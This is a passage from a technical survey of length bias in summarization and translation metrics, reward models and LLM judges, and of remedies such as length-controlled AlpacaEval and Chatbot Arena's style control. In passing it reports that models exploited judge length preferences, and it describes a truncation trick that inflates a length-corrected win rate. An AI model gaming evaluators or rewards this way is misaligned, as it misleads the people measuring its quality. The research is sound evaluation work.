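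For each summary, the network makes two predictions. One is the expected score at the summary's actual length, ŝ_g, and the other is the expected score if the summary were as long as the reference, ŝ_r. With *s* as the actual score, the adjustment is:

adjusted score = s − α × s × (ŝ_g − ŝ_r) / ŝ_g

The parameter α sets how much of the predicted difference to remove. Suppose a summary scores 42, and the network predicts 40 at its actual length and 38 at the reference length. With α = 1, the adjusted score is 39.9. With α = 1/4, it is about 41.5.

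Guo and Vosoughi tested the adjustment on 14 summarization systems, whose summaries of 100 articles people had rated for coherence. With α = 1/4, Kendall's tau between the metrics' rankings and the human ranking rose by 0.1 on average. At its best setting, the method reduced agreement with the human ranking for only one of the 14 metrics. Linear regression reduced agreement for two, and dividing by the score of random sentences, as Sun's group had done, reduced it for five.

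The researchers chose the best α on the same data they used for the test, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. The test also can't show whether the adjustment takes away points that a summary deserved, because coherence has little to do with coverage, which is the main thing a longer summary can offer. Removing a quarter of the predicted length effect worked best, perhaps because much of the effect reflected real quality or because the network's predictions were too imprecise to apply in full.

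### When a language model's probabilities are the score

Another group of metrics, including BARTScore and GPTScore, scores a summary by the probability a language model assigns to its words, given the article or the reference. In *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023) tested 20 such evaluators on summaries of 500 articles from CNN/Daily Mail and 500 from XSum. They mainly examined whether the evaluators favored text from their own underlying model, and found that they did. They also calculated the correlation between score and length.

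Most versions of BARTScore and GPTScore gave longer summaries higher scores when comparing them with the article. Evaluators based on T5 tended to favor shorter summaries, as did those fine-tuned on XSum's one-sentence summaries. BARTScore could therefore favor longer or shorter summaries, depending on its underlying model's training data. The pattern was weaker when the evaluators compared summaries with the reference.

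These correlations don't control for quality. BART models also wrote some of the longest summaries, so an evaluator's bias toward text from its own model could look like a bias toward length. Bias toward its own model can't be the whole explanation, because GPTScore also favored BART's long summaries.

### Adding correct sentences to a correct translation

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, tested quality estimation metrics for translation with better control over quality. MQM scores add up errors, so a long translation usually scores worse than a short one of the same standard. The group avoided this problem by using professional translations that they treated as error-free, so the total should be zero at any length.

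They took the first five segments of each document, each one or two sentences long, and scored the first alone, then the first two together, and so on up to all five. The translations were from English into ten languages. They converted all scores to a 100-point scale on which a minor error lowers the score by 4 points and a major error by 20.

| Metric | Drop from one segment to five, lowest and highest of ten languages |
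|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 4.0–8.0 |
| CometKiwi (a version of COMET) | 1.5–5.6 |
| Gemini 2.0, fine-tuned as a judge | 1.7–5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 1.8–8.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 2.5–9.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 5.4–13.5 |

The average score fell for every metric in every language. The MetricX-24 score fell for about 80% of the documents. It fell less when MetricX-24 had access to references, perhaps because a reference indicates how long a good translation should be.

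The result depends on the translations being free of errors. MetricX-24's drop over the four added segments equals one or two minor errors, so the drop would be correct if professional translators made a small mistake in every two to four segments. Zhang's group acknowledged that minor flaws could accumulate but thought the drops were too large to be explained that way. This argument is convincing for Qwen3-8B's drop of 13.5 points but less so for CometKiwi's smallest drop of 1.5.

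The researchers also inserted errors into the first segment. After a major error, MetricX-24's score changed less as correct segments were added, while a minor error made little difference. The length penalty therefore seems to matter most for good translations.

### Two equally good translations of the same text

A passage with more segments also has a longer source text, so to test whether the metrics preferred shorter or longer wording, Zhang's group needed pairs of translations that differed in length but not in content or quality.

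It is hard to change only the length of a text. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) points out that making a response wordier may also change its style or fluency. The group had a language model rephrase each human translation five times, then used the reference-based MetricX to pick the two best versions. They kept a pair only if its scores differed by between 0.1 and 1 point, to exclude near-duplicates and clear differences in quality. Two professional translators then compared each pair without being told which version was shorter. They rejected 92 of 1,851 pairs, leaving 1,759.

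The table gives the share of pairs in which each metric favored the shorter translation, counting a tie as half. An unbiased metric should score about 50%.

| Metric | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, prompted | 40.6% | 42.2% |

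With roughly 850 to 900 pairs in each direction, chance could move a figure by about 3 points either way, so MetricX-24's 51.9% and xCOMET-XL's 52.4% are consistent with no preference. Over both directions together, the three trained metrics favored shorter translations in 53% to 55% of pairs. Gemini-2.5-Flash favored longer translations by a wider margin. The two small open models showed no clear preference, but they often failed to produce a usable list of errors, so their figures cover only 731 and 940 pairs, which were shorter on average than the rest.

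Results also varied between languages. MetricX-24 favored the shorter translation in 47.3% of English-to-German pairs and 63.7% of English-to-Arabic pairs. Zhang's group checked whether the variation arose because some languages need more words than others to express the same content, but found no consistent relationship.

Using MetricX to select the pairs probably reduced the length preference measured for MetricX-24, because the two versions in each pair already had similar scores from a closely related metric. Its real preference for shorter text could be larger.

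Qwen3-8B's scores dropped the most when the researchers added correct segments, but they favored neither the short nor the long translation of the same text. A single test therefore can't establish which way a metric leans. The drop matters when developers filter texts of different lengths, because long passages will tend to score worse. A preference for shorter or longer wording matters more when they choose among several translations of one sentence.

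### Why MetricX marked down long passages

Zhang's group examined the human ratings that MetricX learns from and found few long examples without errors. This is almost unavoidable, because if 80% of segments are perfect and errors occur independently, only about 33% of five-segment passages are perfect. Length therefore helps predict the number of errors in ordinary translations, but a metric has a length bias if it lowers the score of an error-free passage because it is long. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues had already warned in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (2024) that leading metrics might rely on misleading correlations in their training data.

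Another possibility was that the network was too small to separate length from quality. The group repeated the paired comparison with three sizes of MetricX-24. On translations from English, the metric favored the shorter version in 51.6% of pairs at the smallest size, 53.8% at the middle size and 54.7% at the largest, so more capacity evidently didn't remove that preference. This is only indirect evidence about the drop for long passages, which the paired comparison doesn't measure.

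A more direct test was to change the training. Instead of the total error score, the group trained a new version to predict errors per unit of length:

error density = error score / length of the translation

Human raters find about as many errors per word in long passages as in short ones, so length no longer helps the model predict the right answer during training. When the model scores a translation, a program multiplies the predicted error density by the length to get an ordinary error score.

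The new version had a smaller drop than the original on passages longer than three segments. Its score distribution was also closer to that of the human ratings. Its agreement with human raters stayed within 1.5 points of the original's on every test, and was slightly higher on single sentences and slightly lower on passages of up to 2,000 tokens. These results support the group's explanation, although the remaining drop on shorter passages suggests that training data may not be the only cause.

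The repair wouldn't necessarily remove a preference between two wordings. Suppose one translation has 100 words and another has 120, and each contains one minor error. The longer one has fewer errors per word, 0.0083 instead of 0.01. If the model misses this small difference and predicts 0.01 for both, the longer translation gets an error score of 1.2 instead of the correct 1.

Google also changed how MetricX-25 treats long text. Earlier versions capped error scores at 25 points, but human raters can give higher totals to long, flawed passages. Juraska and colleagues removed the cap and expected this to improve agreement with raters on long segments. The change lets the metric fully penalize a bad long translation, but doesn't address the shortage of good long examples.

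### Long inputs and missed errors

Domhan and Zhu found what looks like the opposite problem in LLM judges. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o translations with real errors that professional translators had marked. The judges saw the translations as single segments, whole documents or groups of five documents, which averaged 103, 507 and 2,713 tokens of source and translation combined. The judges found far fewer errors in a long piece than in the same text split into segments. Haiku and GPT-4o also became less accurate at ranking translation systems.

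This doesn't contradict Zhang's results. In an invented example, a judge reports one false error in a single perfect segment and two in a passage of five such segments. It also reports both real errors in a flawed segment, but only four of the ten in a passage of five such segments. Reported errors rise with length in both cases, but the judge reports too many in the perfect passage and too few in the flawed one. This would bring the scores of good and bad translations closer together and might help explain why the rankings became less accurate.

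When Domhan and Zhu had Claude 3.5 Sonnet list the errors in whole documents, its lists averaged about 300 tokens. Its lists for the separate segments averaged about 1,000 tokens per document when combined. Domhan and Zhu suggested that LLMs rarely encounter tasks that need responses this long. In a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, 99% of responses were shorter than 516 tokens. A judge that has learned to write responses of normal length may stop before it has listed every error.

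Adding five examples of a similar length to the prompt barely helped. Showing the judge the whole document but asking for the errors in only one sentence at a time worked better. This made the error count more stable and still let the judge detect mistakes that depend on context. Its main weakness is that it can't penalize a translation for leaving out an entire sentence, since the judge only checks the sentences that are present. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 43,307 human-rated examples of all three sizes also largely solved the problem, and Domhan and Zhu recommended this where possible.

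Dahan, Bawden and Yvon (2026) reached a similar conclusion about input length in *MetaDocEval*. They introduced errors into translated documents, for example by removing sentences or changing the tense of some verbs, and checked whether metrics scored the unaltered translation higher. LLM-based metrics failed on all but short inputs. Overlapping windows of about three sentences gave the best compromise, because they provided some context but were short enough for a single error to still affect the score.

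### Do LLM judges prefer long text?

In conversation tasks, learned metrics often score longer responses higher. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares spoken responses, measured a length preference of 17.3% for LLM judges and 12.9% for people. Since people also preferred longer responses, probably only part of the judges' preference is a mistake. OpenAI's reward model for summaries had similarly tended to exaggerate a human preference.

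Other tasks give different results. *REPA* (2025) tested judges on pairs of Russian responses. On relevance, GigaChat Lite chose the longer response up to 57% of the time, while GigaChat Max and another model did so less than 40% of the time. These rates don't control for quality, but the judges compared the same pairs, so the responses alone can't explain why the rates differ.

*LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) had models answer questions using passages that all contained the correct answer. GPT favored passages of more than 300 words over ones of normal length in 52% of cases on one dataset and 40% on another, and LLaMA did so in 43.5% and 55.5%. The study found no significant preference overall, probably because the answer took up only a small part of a passage and the model had no use for the rest.

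LLM judges therefore don't always prefer longer text. Whether a judge favors longer or shorter text depends on the task and on what the model learned in training. Even when Zhang's group gave Llama, Qwen and Gemini-2.5-Flash the same instructions and examples, only Gemini clearly favored longer translations.

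## Which of the old remedies were reused for reward models and LLM judges?

Researchers reused most of the old remedies in some form but seldom cited the work on BLEU and ROUGE. The clearest borrowing is the regression on length, which Google researchers took from Stiennon's group. The best-known length correction for LLM judges works in much the same way, but its paper cites neither group. Length penalties and token budgets also returned, mostly to stop output from getting too long, whereas BLEU's penalty applies to output that is too short.

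The old remedies usually relied on a reference length or a preset limit. Chatbot questions often come with neither, so developers have had to choose something else to compare a response's length with.

### Regression on length

Stiennon's group used a regression to estimate how often people would prefer one system's summaries to another's if both were the same length. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) described their own method of adjusting for length as similar. They trained one summarizer on human preferences and another on an LLM's preferences, starting both from the same supervised model. On Reddit posts, summaries averaged 164 characters from the model trained on LLM feedback, 161 from the one trained on human feedback, and 132 from the supervised model.

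For each pair of systems, the group fitted a logistic regression with the length ratio as its only input:

log odds that people prefer A to B = a + b × (length of A / length of B)

Setting the ratio to 1 gives the estimated preference at equal length. The table shows how often people preferred the first system in each pair, before and after this correction:

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
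|---|---|---|
| LLM feedback vs. supervised | 71% → 59% | 63% → 61% |
| Human feedback vs. supervised | 73% → 61% | 64% → 61% |
| LLM feedback vs. human feedback | 50% → 47% | 52% → 50% |

For summaries, the correction removed 12 points, more than half of each trained model's lead over 50%. Stiennon's correction was about 5 points, but that group compared its models with human references, so the two figures measure different things. On a third dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, Lee's group found that neither kind of feedback meaningfully improved on the supervised model after the correction.

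A separate regression for each pair lets the effect of length differ between systems, which Stiennon's single coefficient did not allow. However, swapping the two systems can slightly change the estimate because the regression uses the plain length ratio. If one summary is twice as long as the other, the ratio is either 2 or 0.5, depending on which system is A, and these are not equally far from 1. The logarithm in Stiennon's formula avoids this problem.

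Lee and colleagues acknowledged that the method works only if the regression has learned the true relationship between length and preference. They thought it more principled to add a term to the training objective so that all the models write at similar lengths. Their regression correction also has the main weakness of the older one, because it removes the benefit of any useful content in the extra characters.

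### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each one, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's response with a baseline response, also from GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the tested model's average win rate. At first, the benchmark did not control for length, because people had shown similar length preferences in the data the developers analyzed. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, the developers found that models could exploit the judge's preferences in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

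Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences between a model M and the baseline B:

log odds that the judge prefers M to B = (q_M − q_B) + φ × tanh(length difference / s) + (ψ_M − ψ_B) × d

The first term compares the two models. In the second, the length difference is M's length minus B's, *s* is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ measures how strongly they affect the judge. The third term accounts for each instruction's difficulty, *d*. Setting the length difference to zero and averaging over all instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

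Tanh levels off at 1, so each further increase in length adds less. Its value is 0.76 at one standard deviation and 0.96 at two. In an invented example without the third term, suppose M's responses are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the model term is −0.4 and φ is 0.8. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, and the log odds are −0.4 + 0.61 = 0.21, a win rate of 55%. Without the length term, the win rate is 40%.

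To test the correction, Dubois's group asked the same models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. These are some of the win rates:

| Model | Original score: concise / normal / detailed | Length-controlled: concise / normal / detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 50.0 / 64.3 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 18.3 / 24.6 | 23.0 / 23.7 / 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 15.7 / 24.4 | 18.2 / 25.3 / 30.3 |

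Claude 2.1 could overtake Mixtral on the original score just by adding detail. After the correction, the spread in scores across prompts almost disappeared for Mixtral and shrank greatly for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 2.1 still scored 12 points higher with the detailed prompt than with the concise one. Some of that gain may be deserved, since asking for detail can add useful facts as well as padding.

The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between responses from two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. The comparison covered 38 models, and the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). One version of GPT-4, whose responses were about 56% as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. A model trained from Mistral, whose responses were about 28% longer than the baseline's, fell 8 places. Agreement with the Arena doesn't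 prove that the length bias is gone, because the Arena's voters also tend to favor longer responses.

A length correction can also create a new way to cheat. Dubois's group took GPT-4's responses and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, keeping intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that the model would do well at equal length, which raised its win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. The group added a small penalty on large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model before it attributes them to length. The penalty reduced the manipulated score to 12.2% and left the scores of models that weren't manipulated almost unchanged.

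Dubois and colleagues present the method as an application of causal inference, in which statisticians estimate the direct effect of one factor while holding another fixed. Their reference list does not include Stiennon's paper, Lee's paper or the papers that introduced BLEU and ROUGE, but it includes the paper by Singhal's group on length in human-feedback training, which cites Stiennon. They could have taken the method from Stiennon indirectly, through that paper, but the citation is not evidence that they did.

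Unlike a fixed penalty, φ can be negative, so the correction also works for a judge that prefers short responses. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models on pairs in which one response was an expanded version of the other. Claude leaned toward the shorter response (−0.12), GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and the other three, including a Llama model, favored the longer one (+0.24 to +0.44). When the shorter response was a truncated one, all five usually preferred the complete version.

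The need for a correction may also have declined. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, and found a length bias below 0.011 in all of them. It used a single set of instructions for the judges and warns against generalizing. The two studies measured bias differently, so their figures are not directly comparable, but developers would be unwise to assume that the bias has a fixed direction or size.

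### Chat leaderboards

LMSYS (2024), the organization behind Chatbot Arena, introduced a similar correction for human votes in August 2024. The Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, the same logistic formula that turns a difference between two reward scores into a predicted preference. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to it: response length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold elements. The length feature is:

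(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Li's group cited Dubois for the general approach, but their length feature is closer to Stiennon's because it depends only on the ratio of the two lengths. Responses of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this feature, and responses of 40 and 20 tokens by 0.33, although both gaps are 20 tokens. For small differences, the feature is about half the logarithm of the ratio.

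Length had the largest effect of the four features. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Li and colleagues warned that length and real quality may be correlated. For example, a response that explains its reasoning step by step may be longer and more often correct, and the regression would attribute part of that advantage to style.

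Leaderboards have continued to use and extend the method. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a second leaderboard that is based on people's votes and controls for response length, formatting and loading time. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site found in August 2025 that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, so it returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary formula while it studied the difference. In May 2026 it added two features to several leaderboards, one for a tendency to favor the response on the left and one for models from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation.

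### Why penalties changed direction

BLEU's designers needed to penalize only short output, because precision already lowers the score of long output. A reward model has no such built-in limit, and its scores often rise with length, so developers penalized long output instead.

In one of their experiments, Singhal and colleagues changed the reward as follows:

new reward = reward + (1 − length / N) × σ

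Here *N* is a length they did not want responses to exceed, and σ is the standard deviation of recent rewards. A response of length *N* keeps its reward, a response half as long gains 0.5σ, and a response twice as long loses σ. On two of the three tasks, training with this penalty failed to increase the reward. On the third, conversation, responses averaged 72 tokens instead of 94, and an LLM-based judge preferred them to responses from ordinary training only 44% of the time.

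Singhal's group pointed out that Murray and Chiang had used a similar reward per word in machine translation in 2018 to solve the opposite problem, output that was too short. This is a rare explicit link to the translation literature, though not to BLEU's brevity penalty, because Murray and Chiang were correcting how a system searches for its output.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, used a simpler formula:

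new reward = reward − λ × tokens / 100

With λ = 8, the penalty is 0.08 points per token. A 204-token response loses 16.3 points and a 170-token response loses 13.6, so the shorter one has the higher final score unless the reward model gives the longer one at least 2.7 more points.

They trained a small Llama model four times at each of three settings of λ: 0, 4 and 8. As λ rose, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty (λ = 0), training changed neither confidence nor factual accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

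One likely reason is that a model can save tokens by leaving out expressions of doubt. Reward models also tend to score a confident tone higher. BLEU's brevity penalty stops once the output is as long as the references, but this formula adds to the reward for every deleted token, however short the output already is and whether the token was padding or part of a necessary qualification.

Where a reference exists, developers can still use a remedy closer to the old ones. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model that lists emotion words, which a program compares with a reference list. The program disregards synonyms, so extra words don't lower the score and may produce another match. As with ROUGE recall, the model learned to write too many words. The researchers multiplied the score by a penalty that depends on the number of words in the output and in the reference, as BLEU's penalty does, but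 theirs applies to long output instead of short.

### Token budgets

DUC's assessors and the ROUGE program ignored everything past a fixed limit, and Ziegler's group gave summaries without a suitable ending a reward of −1. Recent training methods often use a softer version. *FLOORA* (2026), which describes a language model for architectural design, gives the formula in full:

- no penalty, if the response has at most L − C tokens
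- (L − C − length) / C, if the response has between L − C and L tokens
- −1, if the response has more than L tokens

*L* is the maximum length, and *C* is the width of the zone just below it. With a maximum of 1,000 tokens and a zone of 200, a response of 800 tokens has no penalty, one of 900 tokens loses 0.5, and one of 1,001 tokens loses 1. Because the penalty grows gradually, the model gets a signal that the limit is near before it starts losing the full point. *Magistral* (2025), on a reasoning model from Mistral, describes the same kind of penalty. Both papers credit it to a method called DAPO, not to the summarization evaluations it resembles.

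Such a budget assumes that one maximum length suits all the tasks in the training set. It has no effect below the zone, so a reward model that favors long responses will still favor them up to that point.

Budgets can also fail by leaving responses too short. *Gazal-R1* (2025), on a medical reasoning model, reports that the soft penalty helped prevent runaway length in roughly the first 150 steps of training. After step 600, the model's responses became much shorter and were no longer detailed enough. The formula doesn't reward responses for being shorter than the penalty zone, so other parts of the training probably contributed. The developers concluded that the penalty was too blunt.

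### Matched lengths and balanced data

Napoles and colleagues compared sentence compression systems only at equal compression rates. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a modern counterpart, AdapAlpaca, which changes AlpacaEval's baseline response to match the length of the response under test. This avoids fitting a regression but requires good baseline responses at many lengths. If the baseline model writes short responses badly, short responses under test will win too easily.

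Another option is to keep the original baseline and sort the comparisons by length. Dubois's group tested a length-balanced win rate, which averages a model's win rate on instructions where it wrote more than the baseline with its win rate on those where it wrote less. This metric had a correlation of 0.95 with Chatbot Arena, but truncation raised the manipulated model's score by 40.8 points. For example, a hypothetical model could cut 790 of its 805 responses to a few characters and lose all of them, then win the other 15 with responses slightly longer than the baseline's. Its ordinary win rate would be 1.9%, but its balanced win rate would be 50%.

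Singhal's group balanced the training data for reward models instead. If preferred responses were 20 tokens longer more often than they were 20 tokens shorter, the researchers discarded some of the longer cases until the numbers matched, and did the same for other length differences. In another experiment they kept the original data and added pairs that ranked the rejected answer to a question above an answer to a different question. The table shows how accurately each reward model predicted preferences, followed by the correlation between its scores and length among responses to the same prompt:

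| Training data | General questions | Technical questions | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% / 0.72 | 70.0% / 0.55 | 80.0% / 0.67 |
| Length-balanced | 52.6% / −0.13 | 61.9% / −0.09 | 73.1% / 0.62 |
| Mismatched answers added | 62.5% / 0.35 | 72.6% / 0.37 | 80.0% / 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation on two tasks but left the reward model for general questions barely better than guessing. It hardly changed the correlation on conversation. Training on mismatched answers worked better overall, weakening the correlation on every task without reducing accuracy. These answers resemble the shuffled summaries that Guo and Vosoughi used to measure length bias, but they were used to train a model rather than to test one.

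The original data was not very unbalanced, with the longer response preferred in only 56% to 63% of pairs. Singhal's group found that the reward models were most confident about pairs where the longer response was preferred, and that their most confident mistakes came from favoring the longer response when the shorter one was preferred. A small set of easy examples may therefore teach a reward model to rely on length even when longer and shorter responses are preferred almost equally often.

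### Removing length from the reward model

Other developers try to separate length from quality inside the reward model. *ODIN* (2024) trains a reward model to predict both length and quality and to keep the two apart. It compares methods by how much quality they achieve at a given length, much as Napoles's group recommended for compression. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) cites Singhal's group on length bias and intervenes when the trained reward model scores a response. It covers paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as well as length.

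These corrections can fail on new data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) adjusts a reward model's score using a probe, a simple model that finds information about length in the reward model's internal values. On data that differed from the data used to build the probe, one reward model's correlation between length and score rose from 0.37 to 0.44 after the adjustment.

Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that fits a curve to rewards at different lengths and subtracts it from the rewards. Across all the AlpacaEval responses, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, the four strongest reward models favored shorter responses after the correction, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. On a set of math problems, all five reward models favored longer responses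 after the correction.

Correlations within a prompt matter more than correlations over all prompts because training compares responses to the same prompt. A correlation over all prompts can be close to zero when a preference for short responses to some prompts offsets a preference for long responses to others. BLEU's brevity penalty had a similar problem, since long translations of some sentences could make up for short translations of others.

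Lamparth's group also surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in reward models and preference training. None reported enough to show that a correction had removed a bias without creating another. The group recommends training a model on the corrected reward, or at least using the reward to select responses, and then checking the resulting responses for length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness.

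### Answers without a reference length

A translation should be about as long as its source requires, and a reference translation roughly indicates that length. A good answer to an open-ended question, such as how to prepare for a job interview, can be 50 words or 500. The later methods therefore use substitutes for the reference length, each partly arbitrary.

Length-controlled AlpacaEval compares models at the length of GPT-4 Turbo's responses, although nothing shows that those responses are the right length. Chatbot Arena uses the length of the other response in each pair. Either reference length is enough to estimate which model would win at equal length, but not to determine how long a response should be.

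For questions with a checkable answer, developers can use the model's own correct responses. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a method by Arora and Zanette that gives wrong answers a reward of 0 and correct ones:

reward = 1 − α × sigmoid((length − mean) / standard deviation)

The mean and standard deviation come from the correct responses to the same prompt, so hard problems can have longer solutions. The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose correct responses average 1,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 200, and α is 0.5. A correct response of 800 tokens then gets 0.87, one of 1,000 tokens gets 0.75, and one of 1,200 tokens gets 0.63. As the model's correct responses get shorter, the mean falls too, and the formula then favors responses shorter than the new mean.

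Another substitute is to measure how much a response can be shortened. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes a metric called ConCISE, which generates compressed versions of a response and uses an LLM judge to check that they keep its meaning. The difference in length estimates the padding, but the estimate's accuracy depends on the judge detecting any meaning lost in compression.

Sun's method of dividing a summary's score by that of random sentences has no direct counterpart, because an open-ended question has no source article to take the sentences from. The nearest equivalent is a length-normalized win rate. Dubois's group calculated it by dividing the win rate by a function of the average length difference, and its correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.96. They credited the idea to suggestions from AlpacaEval's users, not to the summarization literature.

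### Why correcting the evaluation is not enough

A corrected leaderboard changes how models rank, but it doesn't change the reward that trained them. Singhal's group showed why this matters by replacing the reward model with a formula that measures only length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The target *L* was 156 tokens for general questions, 250 for technical questions and 120 for conversation. The table shows average length and how often an LLM-based judge preferred each method's responses to those of the supervised model they started from:

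| Method | General questions | Technical questions | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Trained with a reward model | 230 tokens, 58% | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
| Trained with length only | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
| Longest of eight supervised responses | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |

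Training with a reward based only on length produced almost the same measured gain as training with reward models learned from preference data. A length bias in the judge may explain part of this gain, and a correction could reduce that bias, but it can't explain all of the gain on general questions. There, the length-only model's responses were just 18 tokens longer and won 56% of comparisons, while choosing the longest of eight responses from the supervised model gave even longer responses that won only 48%. An equal-length correction would probably preserve much of the length-only model's lead.

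Singhal's group suggested that the high win rate depended on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which discourages repetition and so pushes the model to add description. Without that penalty, the length-only model wrote 167 tokens and its win rate fell to 53%. The longer responses may therefore have been somewhat better. But a high win rate, whether or not it is corrected for length, doesn't show that the reward model has learned to recognize quality.

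Correcting the evaluation also does not change the model's output. Even if a leaderboard moved the model down, users would still have to read its longer answers. For example, the summarizers that Lee's group trained often added stray periods or spaces at the end, possibly because the reward model scored them higher. The researchers deleted these before showing the summaries to raters, which made the comparison fairer but did not stop the models from producing them.

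*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) argues that a length bias that is harmless in a score people only read becomes unsafe when a model learns to raise that score. In its experiments, whether responses grew longer or shorter depended on how much of the bias the researchers had removed from the reward.

Changes to the training data can work, but not reliably. After training with the length-balanced reward model, answers to technical questions averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the supervised model, and the judge preferred them to answers from ordinary training 57% of the time. In conversation, answers averaged 82 tokens and the judge preferred them only 44% of the time. No other intervention that Singhal's group reported made responses shorter than the supervised model's.

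### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Older form | Later form | Main assumption | Link to the older work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on length | Stiennon's equal-length estimate | Lee and colleagues | The regression can separate length from quality | Cites Stiennon |
| Regression on length | The same | Dubois and colleagues | The same, and the baseline's length is a fair point of comparison | Resemblance; cites causal inference |
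| Regression on length | The same | Li and colleagues | Length and quality have no hidden common cause | Cites Dubois, not Stiennon |
| Penalty | BLEU's brevity penalty | Reward minus a cost per token | Developers can choose the right cost | Resemblance, with the direction reversed |
| Budget | DUC's limits, Ziegler's fixed −1 | Soft penalty near a token limit | One maximum suits every task | Resemblance; credits DAPO |
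| Matched lengths | Equal compression rates | AdapAlpaca, length-balanced win rate | Enough good responses exist at each length | Resemblance |
| Balanced data | Nguyen's training pairs of similar length | Singhal and colleagues | The remaining data still teaches quality | Resemblance |
| Random baseline | Sun's normalized score | No direct counterpart | A source text to sample from | None |
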